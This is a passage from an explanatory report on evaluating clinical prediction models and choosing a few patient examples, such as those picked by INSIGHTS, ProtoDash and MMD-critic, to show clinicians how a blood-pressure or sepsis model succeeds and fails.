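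### Forecasts that are close but useless

For models that forecast a number, such as a blood pressure, developers usually report the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. Suppose a model's hourly forecasts are off by 2 mmHg for 48 stable hours. In the next hour the pressure falls to 55, but the model forecasts 80. Its RMSE over the 49 hours is about 4.1. A second model is off by 5 every hour and forecasts 60 for the last one. Its RMSE is worse, at 5.0, but only its forecast would have warned the doctor of the fall.

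In *Tell me something interesting*, Eini-Porat, Amir and colleagues (2022) asked intensive-care clinicians what they wanted from predictive models. The clinicians' needs differed from what developers were building in what to predict, how far ahead, and how to evaluate the result. They wanted forecasts early enough to act on. When they marked up recordings of vital signs and ranked how interesting different predictions would be, they cared most about patients in danger and changes they would not have expected: values outside the normal range, steady trends, and sudden departures from a trend.

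Two years later, Eini-Porat, Eytan and Shalit (2024), in *Aiming for Relevance*, turned these preferences into three measures of error.

The measure for abnormal values first converts each reading into an importance score, u. The score is close to zero inside the normal range, rises steeply around the limit and then levels off, because a patient with an extremely abnormal reading already needs attention. The cost of a forecast is the difference between the importance of the actual value and that of the predicted one:

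cost = |u(actual) − u(predicted)|

For example, the lower limit might be 65 mmHg, with a curve that runs from 0 to 1 and has a steepness of 0.5. If the pressure is 60 mmHg and the model forecasts 70, the forecast misses that the pressure is below the limit, and the penalty is about 0.85. If the pressure is 80 mmHg and the model forecasts 90, the error is also 10 mmHg, but both values are above the limit and the penalty is less than 0.001.

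The trend measure squares the difference between the predicted slope and the actual one, so that missing a steep change costs far more than missing a gentle one. A team can also give missed falls more weight than missed rises. The measure for sudden changes multiplies the size of the error by how surprising the change was:

cost = (expected slope − actual slope)² × |actual value − predicted value|

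The expected slope comes from extending the recent readings in a straight line. If a stable patient stays stable, the expected and actual slopes are the same and the measure is zero, even if the model forecast a collapse. The measure therefore can't detect false alarms in stable patients, which is one reason to use it with RMSE rather than alone.

The choice of measure changed which model looked best. On blood-pressure records from two intensive-care databases, a neural network had a notably worse RMSE than the other models but scored better than all of them on trends and sudden changes. Eini-Porat and colleagues also trained a network to minimise all three error measures, and tested it on 94 stretches of heart rate that four clinicians had marked as important to predict. Its RMSE on those stretches was 14% lower than a standard network's, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance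 (p = 0.056). This is modest support from a very small group of clinicians, but analysts can use the measures to find the hours that matter in a long recording, and Eini-Porat and colleagues later adapted them to pick patient examples.

### Alarms about patients whom staff are already treating

A correct alarm is of little use if the staff have already acted. In the 2021 Michigan study, the model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics. The other 660 count as successes in the usual statistics, though the alarm added little. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment. *Tempo* (Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues, 2025) mentions another sepsis alert that largely duplicated clinicians'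 judgement. Its developers then rebuilt it to predict further ahead.

The newer sepsis model does better by this standard. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, the area under the curve fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no drop when they kept only scores from before the first antibiotic or blood culture order. But the area fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Some of the model's apparent performance may therefore have come from data showing that doctors already suspected sepsis.

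Analysts can deal with this by recording, for every correct alarm, when the staff first acted. For a blood-pressure forecast, they should also record whether the pressure was already low at the time of the alarm, as it was on average for correct alarms in the dialysis recordings. Otherwise a clinician may see many successes and learn to expect early warnings that the model rarely gives.

### What misclassified patients have in common

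Once the predictions are sorted, the next step is to look for what the failures have in common. Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Comparison of correctly and incorrectly classified patients for in-hospital mortality prediction*, using 58,266 patients from a large American intensive-care database, about one in ten of whom died in hospital. They trained three kinds of algorithm (logistic regression and two methods based on decision trees) and also included predictions from APACHE IV, an established severity score. All four used much the same information from the patient's first 24 hours in intensive care.

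The team repeated the training 100 times, each time holding back a random quarter of the patients for testing. Each patient was in the test group 25 times on average and so received about 100 predictions. If at least 90% of a patient's predictions agreed, the researchers used the agreed result as the final prediction. The table also gives the share of each group who were on a ventilator when their breathing rate was most abnormal.

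| Prediction and outcome | Patients | On a ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to survive, survived | 34,056 (58.4%) | 12% |
| Predicted to survive, died | 546 (0.9%) | 17% |
| Predictions disagreed | 13,108 (22.5%) | 36% |
| Predicted to die, survived | 6,572 (11.3%) | 61% |
| Predicted to die, died | 3,984 (6.8%) | 69% |

Consistent predictions of survival were right 98% of the time, but consistent predictions of death were right only 38% of the time. The second figure is low partly because the thresholds gave equal weight to the share of deaths caught and the share of survivors correctly identified, which produces many false alarms when so few patients die.

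The misclassified patients resembled patients with the same prediction rather than those with the same outcome. Survivors whom the models predicted would die were sicker than other survivors, and patients who died despite a prediction of survival had looked healthier than the others who died. No single measurement separated the right predictions from the wrong ones. A score that combined how abnormal a patient's measurements were separated the groups more clearly, although it too varied mainly with the prediction.

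The useful comparison for finding a warning sign to teach clinicians is between patients who received the same prediction, because a clinician responding to an alarm knows the prediction but not the outcome. An analyst who instead compared the false predictions of death with the correct predictions of survival would find five times as many patients on ventilators, and might conclude that the models do poorly on ventilated patients. But ventilation was even more common among the patients whose deaths the models predicted correctly. In this study, comparing patients with the same prediction revealed little that would help a clinician judge an alarm, except that most predictions of death were wrong.

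Several algorithms made the same mistakes on these patients, so switching algorithms would not have helped much. The information needed to classify them correctly may have been missing from the data, or may have emerged only after the first day. These patients also stayed in hospital longer, which gave their condition more time to change.

### Searching for subgroups

Analysts can start with subgroups that clinicians already recognise, such as patients on dialysis or patients just out of surgery. In Boston, the most informative divisions were by the urgency of the patient's condition and the place of treatment. The area under the curve varied only from 0.88 to 0.92 between racial groups, but for predicting sepsis within eight hours it was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The overall figure of 0.89 was high in large part because 68% of visits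 ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Hardly any of those patients had sepsis, and the model could easily rank them below the sick ones. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the area under the curve was 0.75.

The model was worse at ranking admitted patients, but its alarms about them were more likely to be correct because about 10% of them had sepsis, compared with 0.3% of those who went home. The poorer ranking is therefore not a reason for clinicians to trust alarms less in admitted patients. Analysts who report that a model "does badly" in a subgroup need to say which kind of failure they mean.

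Software can also search for subgroups that nobody thought to define. Some programs test combinations of conditions, such as "over 75, on dialysis and admitted at night", and list those with unusually high error rates. Tempo, which Sivaraman and colleagues built, uses such rules to find subgroups and lets clinicians inspect and edit them. Other programs use clustering to group patients with similar measurements, and analysts then calculate the error rate in each group. Clustering can reveal patterns that no simple rule captures, but doctors can't use a cluster until someone works out how to recognise its members at the bedside.

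The more subgroups analysts test, the more apparent strengths and weaknesses they will find by chance. Suppose a model fails on exactly 10% of patients of every kind, and analysts test 100 separate subgroups of 30 patients each. Each subgroup has about a 2.6% chance of seven or more failures. The analysts should therefore expect two or three subgroups with a failure rate of at least 23%, and there is a 93% chance of at least one. About four other subgroups will have no failures at all. A hospital that based its teaching on these results would warn clinicians about some patients and reassure them about others, even though the model fails equally often on both.

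To guard against this, analysts can search for subgroups in one half of the data and check them in the other half, where a chance result will usually fall back towards the average. They should also report how many subgroups they tried and give more weight to findings that make clinical sense. Subgroups with very few cases need particular care. Of the 1,397 obstetric admissions in the Boston study, only one had sepsis under each of two definitions. The area under the curve was 0.04 by one definition and 0.80 by the other, so neither figure is a useful measure of how the model performs on obstetric patients.

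If a model has not failed on any of n patients in a subgroup, its true failure rate there could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because a model with failure rate p gets n patients right in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. With 30 patients and no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. A hospital would need around 300 patients without a failure to bring that limit down to 1%.

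### Outcomes that experts dispute

All of this assumes that the hospital knows what happened to each patient, which for many conditions is a matter of opinion. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis. Sepsis was present in 5,832 visits under a definition common in research, 2,366 under one used for hospital quality reporting and 3,881 under one used for public-health surveillance. The area under the curve was 0.89, 0.94 and 0.85 respectively. The same alarm could easily be correct under one definition and false under another.

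The research definition also requires that doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If the staff never noticed a patient's sepsis, the patient counts as not having had it, and a correct alarm counts as false.

X-ray labels have similar problems. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 secondary-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI. The AI's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, measured against the labels in the public database that supplied the images. A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then regraded the images without seeing those labels, and placed 23 of them in a doubtful category between healthy and arthritic. Most of the apparent benefit had come from those 23 images. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only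 from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

The new grades also changed which of the AI's answers were right. The panel found arthritis in five knees that the database listed as healthy. The AI had classified three of these as arthritic and two as healthy, so three apparent false alarms became correct answers and two apparent successes became missed cases. The students were not clinicians. The panel's grades may also be no better than the originals, since its members agreed only slightly more than chance would predict on the full grading scale. But the experiment shows how a hospital could choose a "failure" to teach from and then find that other experts agree with the model's answer.

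A hospital can reduce the risk by asking at least two clinicians to review each candidate example without seeing the model's prediction. If the reviewers disagree, analysts should mark the outcome as disputed. Dropping these patients would make the model look better than it is on borderline patients, who may be the ones clinicians most want help with.

### Treatment that makes a good warning look false

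When a doctor gives treatment after an alarm and the pressure holds, nobody can tell whether the alarm was false, so a model's record also depends on how analysts count these cases. Suppose a model raises 100 alarms. The pressure falls after 40 of them. After 35, a doctor gives treatment and the pressure holds, and after the other 25 it holds without treatment. If analysts count every alarm without a fall as false, 40% of the alarms were correct. If they leave out the 35 treated patients, as Rellum's team did, the figure is 62% (40 of 65). If treatment prevented a fall in all 35, it is 75%. Leaving out the treated patients also biases the figure, because doctors tend to treat those who look most ill. Reporting the range is more honest, as is keeping these patients out of any set of clear successes or failures.

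Treatment can also make a dangerous prediction look right. Sivaraman and colleagues recall a pneumonia model in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death, because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. A low-risk prediction for such a patient would usually match the outcome and count as a success, but a doctor who held back treatment because of it could do serious harm.

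When clinicians can see the alerts, a model can also look more accurate than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which help to meet the research definition of sepsis, so the alert partly creates the outcome that confirms it. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, although the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new model arrived. A silent run avoids this problem because nobody sees the alerts, but doctors can still prevent events by treating patients who look ill to them.

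## Selecting a small set of patients to show

A hospital that has sorted a model's predictions has thousands of possible patient examples, but a busy clinician will look at perhaps six to ten. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, use the term "budget" for the number of cases a person is willing to inspect to understand a model. 10,000 stretches of patient record yield about 10²¹ different sets of six, far too many for software to compare. Most methods instead define a way to score how good a set is and build one greedily, adding at each step the example that raises the score most.

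The simplest alternative is to draw patients at random. Nobody can accuse the analyst of picking flattering cases, and on average the share of failures in the set will match the model's failure rate. But small random sets often miss the model's failures. If a model is right for 90% of patients, a random set of six has a 53% chance of containing none, and a set of ten has a 35% chance. Small sets are even more likely to miss rarer events. In Koebe's data, staff started a drug in only 0.2% of the fifteen-minute windows, so ten random windows would include a treatment start about 2% of the time.

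### Typical patients and unusual ones

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that typical cases alone rarely give people a good grasp of complex data. Their method, MMD-critic, first picks typical cases, called prototypes. It then picks "criticisms", which are cases the prototypes fail to represent. To do this it needs a measure of similarity that is close to 1 for nearly identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. Jitkrittum (2017), in a set of slides about the method, splits the score for prototypes into relevance minus redundancy:

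score = 2 × (average similarity of the prototypes to all cases) − (average similarity among the prototypes)

The second average includes each prototype's similarity to itself. The score is highest when the prototypes appear in the same proportions as the cases they represent, so a small set can leave out rare events. Suppose 90% of a unit's blood-pressure windows are flat and look identical, while the other 10% all show the same fall. Five flat prototypes score 0.8, and so do four flat prototypes and one fall. Including a fall improves the score only in a set of six or more. For an event that occurs in 1% of windows, including one improves the score only if the set has more than 50 prototypes.

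The criticisms are meant to fill such gaps. The software selects cases whose average similarity to the whole dataset differs most from their average similarity to the prototypes. An extra term in the score keeps the criticisms different from one another.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on four people, who assigned photographs of animals to groups such as red fox and kit fox. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone and 55% with randomly chosen photographs. With a much larger collection of photographs, they were right 56% of the time, about the same as with the random selection. Jitkrittum lists the tiny number of participants among the open questions about the work. The participants were also learning what the groups looked like, which is different from learning when a model is right.

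*ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) has the same aim but gives each chosen case a weight, so it selects rare cases much sooner. In the unit with 90% flat windows, the first pick would be a flat window with a weight of 0.9. That example accounts for all the flat windows, so the second pick would be a fall, with a weight of 0.1. The examples with the lowest weights serve as criticisms.

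ProtoDash can also represent one set of cases with examples from another. Gurumoorthy and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by gradually skewing the target set towards a single digit. As they did, ProtoDash picked more examples of that digit from an unskewed source and gave them more weight. A hospital could similarly represent the patients of a small unit with examples from its wider records.

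Both methods summarise the patients rather than the model. Their scores do not include the model's prediction unless an analyst adds it to the description of each case. SP-LIME, the selection rule that Ribeiro and colleagues propose, does take the model into account. It starts with a local explanation of each prediction, then gives every input an overall importance:

importance of an input = √(sum of its contributions over all cases)

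A set's score is the total importance of the inputs that appear in at least one of its explanations. If the set already includes a forecast that depended on falling blood pressure and a sedative, another forecast with the same explanation adds nothing to the score, but one that depended on kidney function adds the full importance of that input. Greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the best possible score. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to choose between two text classifiers after reading six documents. People chose better when SP-LIME had selected the documents than when the documents were random.

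SP-LIME helps a reader see which information a model uses. It does not use the accuracy of the predictions to select examples, so a correct prediction and a wrong one with the same explanation are interchangeable in the selection.

### How INSIGHTS picks examples

Unlike these methods, INSIGHTS, which Eini Porat and colleagues published in May 2026, was designed for continuous recordings, in which the same fall in pressure may start at different times in different patients. The software cuts out a window around each reading, with a fixed number of readings before and after. The surrounding readings are needed because a pressure of 70 is unremarkable in a patient who has been at 70 all night but worrying in one who was at 95 half an hour ago.

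Each window then gets three scores, which the paper calls utilities:

trend score = w × (slope over the window)²

range score = u(reading)

sudden-change score = (slope before the reading − slope over the whole window)²

In the trend score, w is a weight that analysts can set separately for rises and falls. In the range score, u is the importance curve from the 2024 error measures. Analysts can add their own scores or drop any that make no sense for their data. For example, they could drop the range score for share prices, which have no normal range.

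The software sorts the windows into three queues, one for each score, with the highest-scoring windows first. To decide which queue goes first, it divides each queue's top score by the standard deviation of that queue's scores. The first example is the top window in the first queue. The software then moves from queue to queue and considers a few of the highest-scoring windows in each, leaving out any that overlap with an earlier choice.

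From these candidates, the software picks the one whose nearest match in the set is farthest away. It measures distance with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the timing of two curves to line them up before adding up their differences. Two similar falls that begin at different times therefore count as nearly the same. The rejected candidates go back into the queue. Once the set has enough events, the software can add a few windows with median scores to show ordinary behaviour.

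### A selection worked by hand

Suppose an analyst has six windows, each with five readings of mean arterial pressure in mmHg, and wants three events and one ordinary case. Each window is centered on its middle reading. The lower limit is 65, u has a steepness of 0.5, and falls count twice as much as rises in the trend score. No reading is high enough for the upper limit to matter.

| Window | Readings | Range | Sudden change | Trend |
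|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58, 58, 58, 58, 58 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 82, 82, 82, 62, 62 | 0.00 | 25 | 50 |
| C | 82, 82, 82, 82, 60 | 0.00 | 30.25 | 60.5 |
| D | 80, 79, 78, 77, 76 | 0.00 | 0 | 2 |
| E | 70, 70, 70, 82, 82 | 0.08 | 9 | 9 |
| F | 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

In window C, the pressure falls by 22 over four steps, a slope of −5.5. It was flat up to the middle reading, so the expected slope is zero. The sudden-change score is therefore 5.5² = 30.25, and the trend score is twice that.

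The range queue goes first because it has the highest top score, 2.7 standard deviations. Sudden change is next at 2.43, followed by trend at 2.41. The first patient picked is A, whose pressure is low throughout.

The two best windows in the sudden-change queue are C and B. Their distances from A are 98 and 80, so the software picks C. The next candidates, from the trend queue, are B, with a score of 50, and E, with a score of 9. B differs from C by 22 when compared reading by reading, but the distance is only 4 after time warping because B shows almost the same fall one step earlier. E's nearest match in the set is also C, at a distance of 58. The software therefore picks E, a patient whose pressure recovers, even though B has a much higher score.

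For the ordinary case, the software picks from the middle of the trend queue. E and D are both there, and E is already in the set, so the software adds D. The set now shows the clinician a pressure that stays low, a sudden fall, a recovery and a slight downward drift.

### Striking events and model errors

The six windows contain no forecasts, and the software didn't use any to choose the four examples, so it would have picked the same four regardless of how good the model was.

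Suppose the model's forecast was off by 2 mmHg for the fall in window C and by 20 mmHg for the fall in window B. The set would then include the fall the model predicted and leave out the one it missed. The 2024 sudden-change measure includes the forecast error, so B would score 500, C would score about 60, and B would come first. For INSIGHTS, the team removed the error from the formulas so that summaries could include successes as well as failures. The aim is sensible, but removing the error leaves the mix of successes and failures to chance.

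False alarms are a bigger problem. If the model forecasts 58 for the patient in window F, whose pressure stays at 80, the forecast is badly wrong, but F scores close to zero in every queue because the patient remained stable. INSIGHTS will hardly ever show a false alarm about a stable patient, except by chance among the median cases. Most new alarms in the dialysis recordings were false, and a clinician could study an INSIGHTS summary of such a model without learning that most of its new alarms are false.

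A hospital could fix this without changing the algorithm, because INSIGHTS accepts any scoring function. The 2024 range measure, for example, would give the false alarm in F a score of 0.97. Eini-Porat and colleagues suggested using their measures to find cases for reviewing a model's performance. An analyst could add separate queues for missed events and false alarms, and still use the distance rule to avoid near-duplicates.

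### How well the method finds events

Eini Porat and colleagues first tested whether INSIGHTS finds different kinds of event. They used 1,000 artificial recordings, each 500 steps long, containing four types of event: gradual changes, two kinds of sudden surge, and values outside the normal range. The table shows what share of the four types appeared in summaries of different sizes.

| Method | 6 examples | 8 examples | 10 examples |
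|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| MMD-critic | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| ProtoDash | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| INSIGHTS | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With six examples, ProtoDash missed one of the four types, but with ten it included all four. Every example that either method picked contained an event, compared with one in six for random choice. MMD-critic found no events with six examples, as one might expect, since its score gives little credit for including rare cases. The weights in ProtoDash may explain why it did much better.

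The team also tried a version of INSIGHTS with a simpler measure of difference that ignores timing. It found only 75% of the event types at all three sizes, which suggests that the time-warping rule accounted for the full version's better results in small sets.

This test favours INSIGHTS because the artificial events are trends, surges and abnormal values, the same features that its three scores measure. The test shows that the algorithm works as designed, but not whether those are the right events for teaching clinicians about a model.

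A second test used 120 overnight recordings of brain activity during sleep, with events such as brief arousals and bursts of rapid waves called spindles. The team adapted the scores to features that sleep researchers use. INSIGHTS found 80% of the event types, and all its examples contained an event. Random selection found none. ProtoDash and MMD-critic ran out of computing resources, even when given only 30% of the recordings on a server with 500 gigabytes of memory. Their running time grows roughly with the square of the amount of data, while that of INSIGHTS grows only slightly faster than the amount of data. For a hospital with years of monitor recordings, this difference in running time may matter more than missing one event type.

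### Whether people learn from the examples

The largest test with people used share prices. Eini Porat and colleagues recruited 103 participants, mainly students in science and engineering, and showed each of them six examples of a model's predictions for Microsoft, Amazon or General Electric shares. The model simply repeated the last price with some random noise. In each of four questions, participants then saw a new price curve with three possible sets of predictions and had to pick the set that came from the model they had seen.

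The 49 participants who saw an INSIGHTS summary got 77% of the questions right, and the 54 who saw a ProtoDash summary got 68%. Guessing would give 33%. The difference between the groups could be chance (p = 0.08). Both groups got around 80% on two of the questions, and the INSIGHTS group did about 20% better on the other two. The INSIGHTS group also rated its explanation as more complete and the task as less demanding, but most of the other ratings did not differ significantly.

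Every group saw examples, so the study can't show how much participants learned from either set. Participants who had seen none might still have done better than chance by guessing, for example, that a model's predictions follow the price closely. The model also behaved the same way in all cases, so the questions didn't test whether participants could learn that a forecast is reliable for one kind of patient and unreliable for another. Clinicians have to do this harder task.

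The interviews with three intensive-care clinicians are closer to hospital practice. Each clinician saw three summaries of a heart-rate model in random order, one with examples chosen at random, one with examples chosen by ProtoDash and one with examples chosen by INSIGHTS. Each example also showed other vital signs, such as blood oxygen and breathing rate. With the INSIGHTS summary, the clinicians commented on the widest range of behaviour, including how the model handled oscillations, trends and sudden events. With the ProtoDash summary, they mostly noticed the model's caution and the way it followed trends. They made hardly any observations with the random summary.

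The order in which clinicians saw the summaries affected what they learned, which supports the comparison. A clinician who started with the INSIGHTS summary learned nothing more from the other two, while those who started with another summary noticed much more once they reached INSIGHTS. One clinician worked out that the model relied heavily on the last three readings, which matched a setting in the model. This is the best evidence in the study that an expert can infer how a model works from a few examples, though it comes from one person.

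The clinicians found all but one of the INSIGHTS examples informative, compared with one or two of the random ones. They thought the ProtoDash examples were useful individually but too alike. They also wanted to know which inputs had influenced each prediction.

The clinicians suggested several uses, and one clinician stressed choosing between models. The interviews did not test this use or the ideas about trust and shift handover.

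The clinicians trusted the model even after seeing the random summary, from which they had learned almost nothing. They may have recognised that the model was good, or any neat set of graphs may make a model look trustworthy. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed to show a poor model as well and see whether trust fell. They showed only one model, so the study did not test trust calibration.

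### How selection distorts apparent accuracy

Any deliberate selection can also mislead clinicians about how often a model is right. Suppose a model was right for 900 of 1,000 past patients, and an analyst shows three successes and three failures so that clinicians can compare them. A clinician who assumes the set is representative will think the model is right half the time. To keep the correct proportion with three failures, the analyst would need to show 27 successes, or 30 patients in all. A set of ten in the correct proportion has only one failure, which is too few to reveal a pattern.

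The distortion can also make a model look better than it is. Only 22% of the new alarms in the dialysis recordings were correct, so showing three correct alarms beside three false ones would make an alarm look more than twice as reliable as it was.

Readers may not give much weight to a model's true accuracy, even when it is printed beside the examples. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), laypeople predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again, with help from a model. Some participants were told how accurate the model had been on earlier data. Halfway through, everyone learned how accurate it had been on the cases they had just seen. When that second figure was only 55%, the first had at most a very small effect on their trust in the model from then on.

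These participants had good reason to believe the second figure, since it described the model's performance on their own task. Clinicians can be told that someone chose the examples on purpose, but this warning may not be enough. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, a paper on how people judge repeated arguments, reports that lopsided samples still sway people who have been explicitly reminded about them.

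The wording of an accuracy figure also affects how much people trust a model. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that people trying to detect deception trusted a model more when given any statement of its accuracy, even that it was right only 50% of the time. Explaining the accuracy as a frequency reduced this effect, so "right for 90 of 100 past patients" is probably better than "90% accurate".

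The analyst's choice of failures also affects how accurate the model seems. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) showed people 30 sentences from shoppers' descriptions of laptops or jackets, each with a label from a fictional classifier. Three versions of the classifier each made eight mistakes, so all three were 73% accurate. Participants estimated the accuracy at 66% when the mistakes were on easy sentences, 73% when they were on difficult ones and 78% when they were on sentences that nobody could classify reliably. Some participants agreed with the label when they were in doubt.

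A set of examples could easily mislead clinicians about how much to trust a model. They may trust it too little if the failures shown are drops in blood pressure that any nurse would have predicted, or too much if the failures are all borderline cases, which they may excuse. Analysts should therefore choose failures that resemble the model's usual errors, or state clearly that they have not.

A false impression of accuracy could then affect how clinicians respond to individual forecasts. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that people's willingness to follow a model generally depended more on its stated and observed accuracy than on its confidence in a prediction. A clinician who thinks the model is right half the time may therefore discount a forecast even when the model assigns it a high probability.

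One way to correct the impression is to label each example with the number of past patients it represents, much as ProtoDash does with its weights. In the set of six, each success would stand for 300 patients and each failure for about 33. None of these experiments tested such labels, and all of them studied members of the public or other people outside medicine, so a hospital would have to check that its staff read the labels correctly.

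### Representative, dramatic or failure-weighted sets

Six to ten examples cannot teach clinicians everything about a model, so a hospital has to decide what it most wants them to learn. A representative set shows what working with the model is usually like and gives the fairest impression of its accuracy. It suits a model that predicts common events. If the events are rare, the set will consist mostly of periods when the model correctly raised no alarm.

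A dramatic set, such as the one INSIGHTS builds by default, mostly shows moments when a forecast could change treatment. The intensive-care clinicians found events far more informative than quiet stretches, although one said that an example without an event could show the model's routine behaviour. However, a dramatic set gives little information about false alarms, and the reader cannot tell from it how rare the events are.

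A failure-weighted set consists mostly of cases the model got wrong. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), a research agenda for data visualisation, proposes galleries of failures to help people spot systematic errors, but warns that showing where the failures come from is harder. Such a set contains the information a clinician most needs to know when to overrule a model, but it also carries the greatest risk of under-trust, because of algorithm aversion.

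For trust calibration, the strongest case is for a set weighted toward failures, with each failure paired with a success that had the same prediction, so that the clinician can look for a difference noticeable at the bedside. If there isn't one, as with most of the predictions of death in Stenwig's study, she should learn that too. The studies of INSIGHTS did not compare the three kinds of set, so this argument rests on reasoning rather than direct evidence.

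The hospital can decide how many examples of each kind of prediction to show before anyone picks a patient. For a model that warns of falls in blood pressure and does worse on dialysis patients, a set of ten might include two correct and two false alarms from dialysis patients, the same from other patients, and two falls the model missed. Software or an experienced clinician could then choose the patients. But these equal numbers make the model look equally reliable in both groups, so clinicians will learn that it does worse on dialysis patients only if the hospital prints the model's actual share of correct alarms beside each group.

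## Deciding what to show about each patient

If a graph of falling blood pressure is labelled "false alarm", the model may have been wrong, a nurse may have given fluid in time, or a sensor may have slipped. Once a hospital has chosen which patients to show, it has to decide which details to print beside each graph so that clinicians draw the right conclusion.

### A complete example card

The card below describes a dialysis patient who, like all the figures, is invented. The model predicts whether mean arterial pressure will fall below 65 mmHg in the next fifteen minutes, and the monitor sounds an alarm when the risk reaches 40%. The last column gives the mistake that each item should prevent, and is not part of the card.

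| Item | On the card | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | Graph from 12:00 to 14:00: steady at 80, the patient's usual pressure, then a slow fall to 71 from 13:20. A line marks 65. | Crediting the model with a warning when the pressure was already low |
| Other vital signs | Heart rate 84–88, oxygen saturation 97%, breathing rate 16. No gaps in the recording. | Taking a faulty sensor for a change in the patient |
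| Forecasts at the time | 13:30: 18%. 13:45: 35%. 14:00: 62%, alarm. | Judging the model by a later forecast, made when the outcome was clearer |
| What followed | Lowest pressure 68 at 14:08, back to 75 by 14:15 | Confusing a near miss with an alarm about a completely stable patient |
| Treatment | 13:30 to 14:15: no fluid, no drug to raise the pressure, no change to the dialysis machine | Mistaking a fall that staff prevented for a false alarm |
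| Subgroup and record | Dialysis: 48 of 160 alarms correct (30%), 52 patients. Others: 330 of 600 correct (55%), 410 patients. | Assuming that the model is equally reliable for everyone |
| Reason for selection | One of two examples standing for 112 false alarms in dialysis patients | Reading the mix of cards as the model's accuracy |

The treatment entry starts half an hour before the alarm because fluid given at 13:50 could still be holding the pressure up at 14:10. It also covers the dialysis machine because staff can respond to a falling pressure by slowing the machine's fluid removal.

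The record includes the number of patients because one unstable patient can set off dozens of alarms. In the recordings that Monard's team studied, tens of thousands of false alarms came from only 40 people. The counts also show how precise a percentage is. Three correct alarms out of 10 and 48 out of 160 are both 30%. With 3 out of 10, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. With 48 out of 160, the range narrows to roughly 23% to 38%, or somewhat wider if a few patients account for many of the alarms.

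A card about a missed fall in pressure needs a different figure, because no alarm sounded. It could show that 42 of the 90 falls in dialysis patients had no alarm. The percentage of alarm-free periods in which pressure held steady would mislead the reader, because it is close to 100% for almost any model of a rare event.

Clinicians have asked for most of these items. Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2021), in *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, interviewed five clinicians at a children's hospital about a model that estimates the risk of cardiac arrest in the next ten minutes. Four said they gave a model's output less weight when they knew of a problem with the data, such as a detached sensor. All five said they would go back to the patient if the risk was rising, however uncertain the score was, which is a reason to show the earlier forecasts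 as well as the latest one. The researchers also cite a design study in which nurses wanted to see vital signs, treatments and the patient's usual values alongside the forecast.

A card can't show everything clinicians use at the bedside. Three of the five relied partly on a gut feeling informed by the patient's colour and sweating, which a monitor does not record. Someone reading the card may therefore be convinced by an alarm that the nurse in the room had good reason to doubt.

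Too much detail is also a risk. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists who use AI every day and 10 AI experts. One radiologist warned against cluttering the screen. Ten cards with seven items each would give a clinician 70 things to read. A hospital could print the subgroup's record once for all the cards it applies to, and put the outcome and treatment on the back if staff will use the cards for practice. Nobody has yet tested whether a card like this improves clinicians' decisions.

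### The model's record on the unit's own patients

Clinicians may care more about the record than anything else on the card. In 2025, McCradden and colleagues published interviews with 15 clinicians and one machine-learning specialist, mostly from a children's hospital in Toronto. Each interview simulated an intensive-care handover for a four-month-old baby with trisomy 18, a serious genetic condition, who was on a ventilator after heart surgery. Participants made a plan for the baby, then saw a model's forecast of a 60% chance that staff could remove the breathing tube without having to put it back within 48 hours. After that, they saw seven displays about the model and its forecast.

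Participants most consistently wanted to know how the model had performed on patients in their own unit. One display described the model's training, testing and regulatory approval, but they felt this did not tell them how to interpret the forecast for a particular baby. Most asked whether the training data had included similar children. Several said their own experience with the model would convince them more than statistics would. Participants also stressed the value of learning which kinds of error the model tended to make. An example summary could give clinicians some of that experience before they start using the model.

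A record from one unit is based on fewer patients than a record from the whole hospital, so the card could give both figures, each with its number of patients.

These interviews show what clinicians ask for, which may not be what helps them. The interviews were about a hypothetical model, and most of the participants worked in one hospital. Wang's experiment provides some evidence that the information they asked for would help, since its participants made better decisions when they knew how an AI had performed on similar earlier cases.

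Nearly all participants chose to leave the tube in. They generally accepted the forecast but thought they could do more to prepare the baby first. A card should therefore show whether the forecast came true without implying that staff who did something else were wrong.

### Explanations made from past patients

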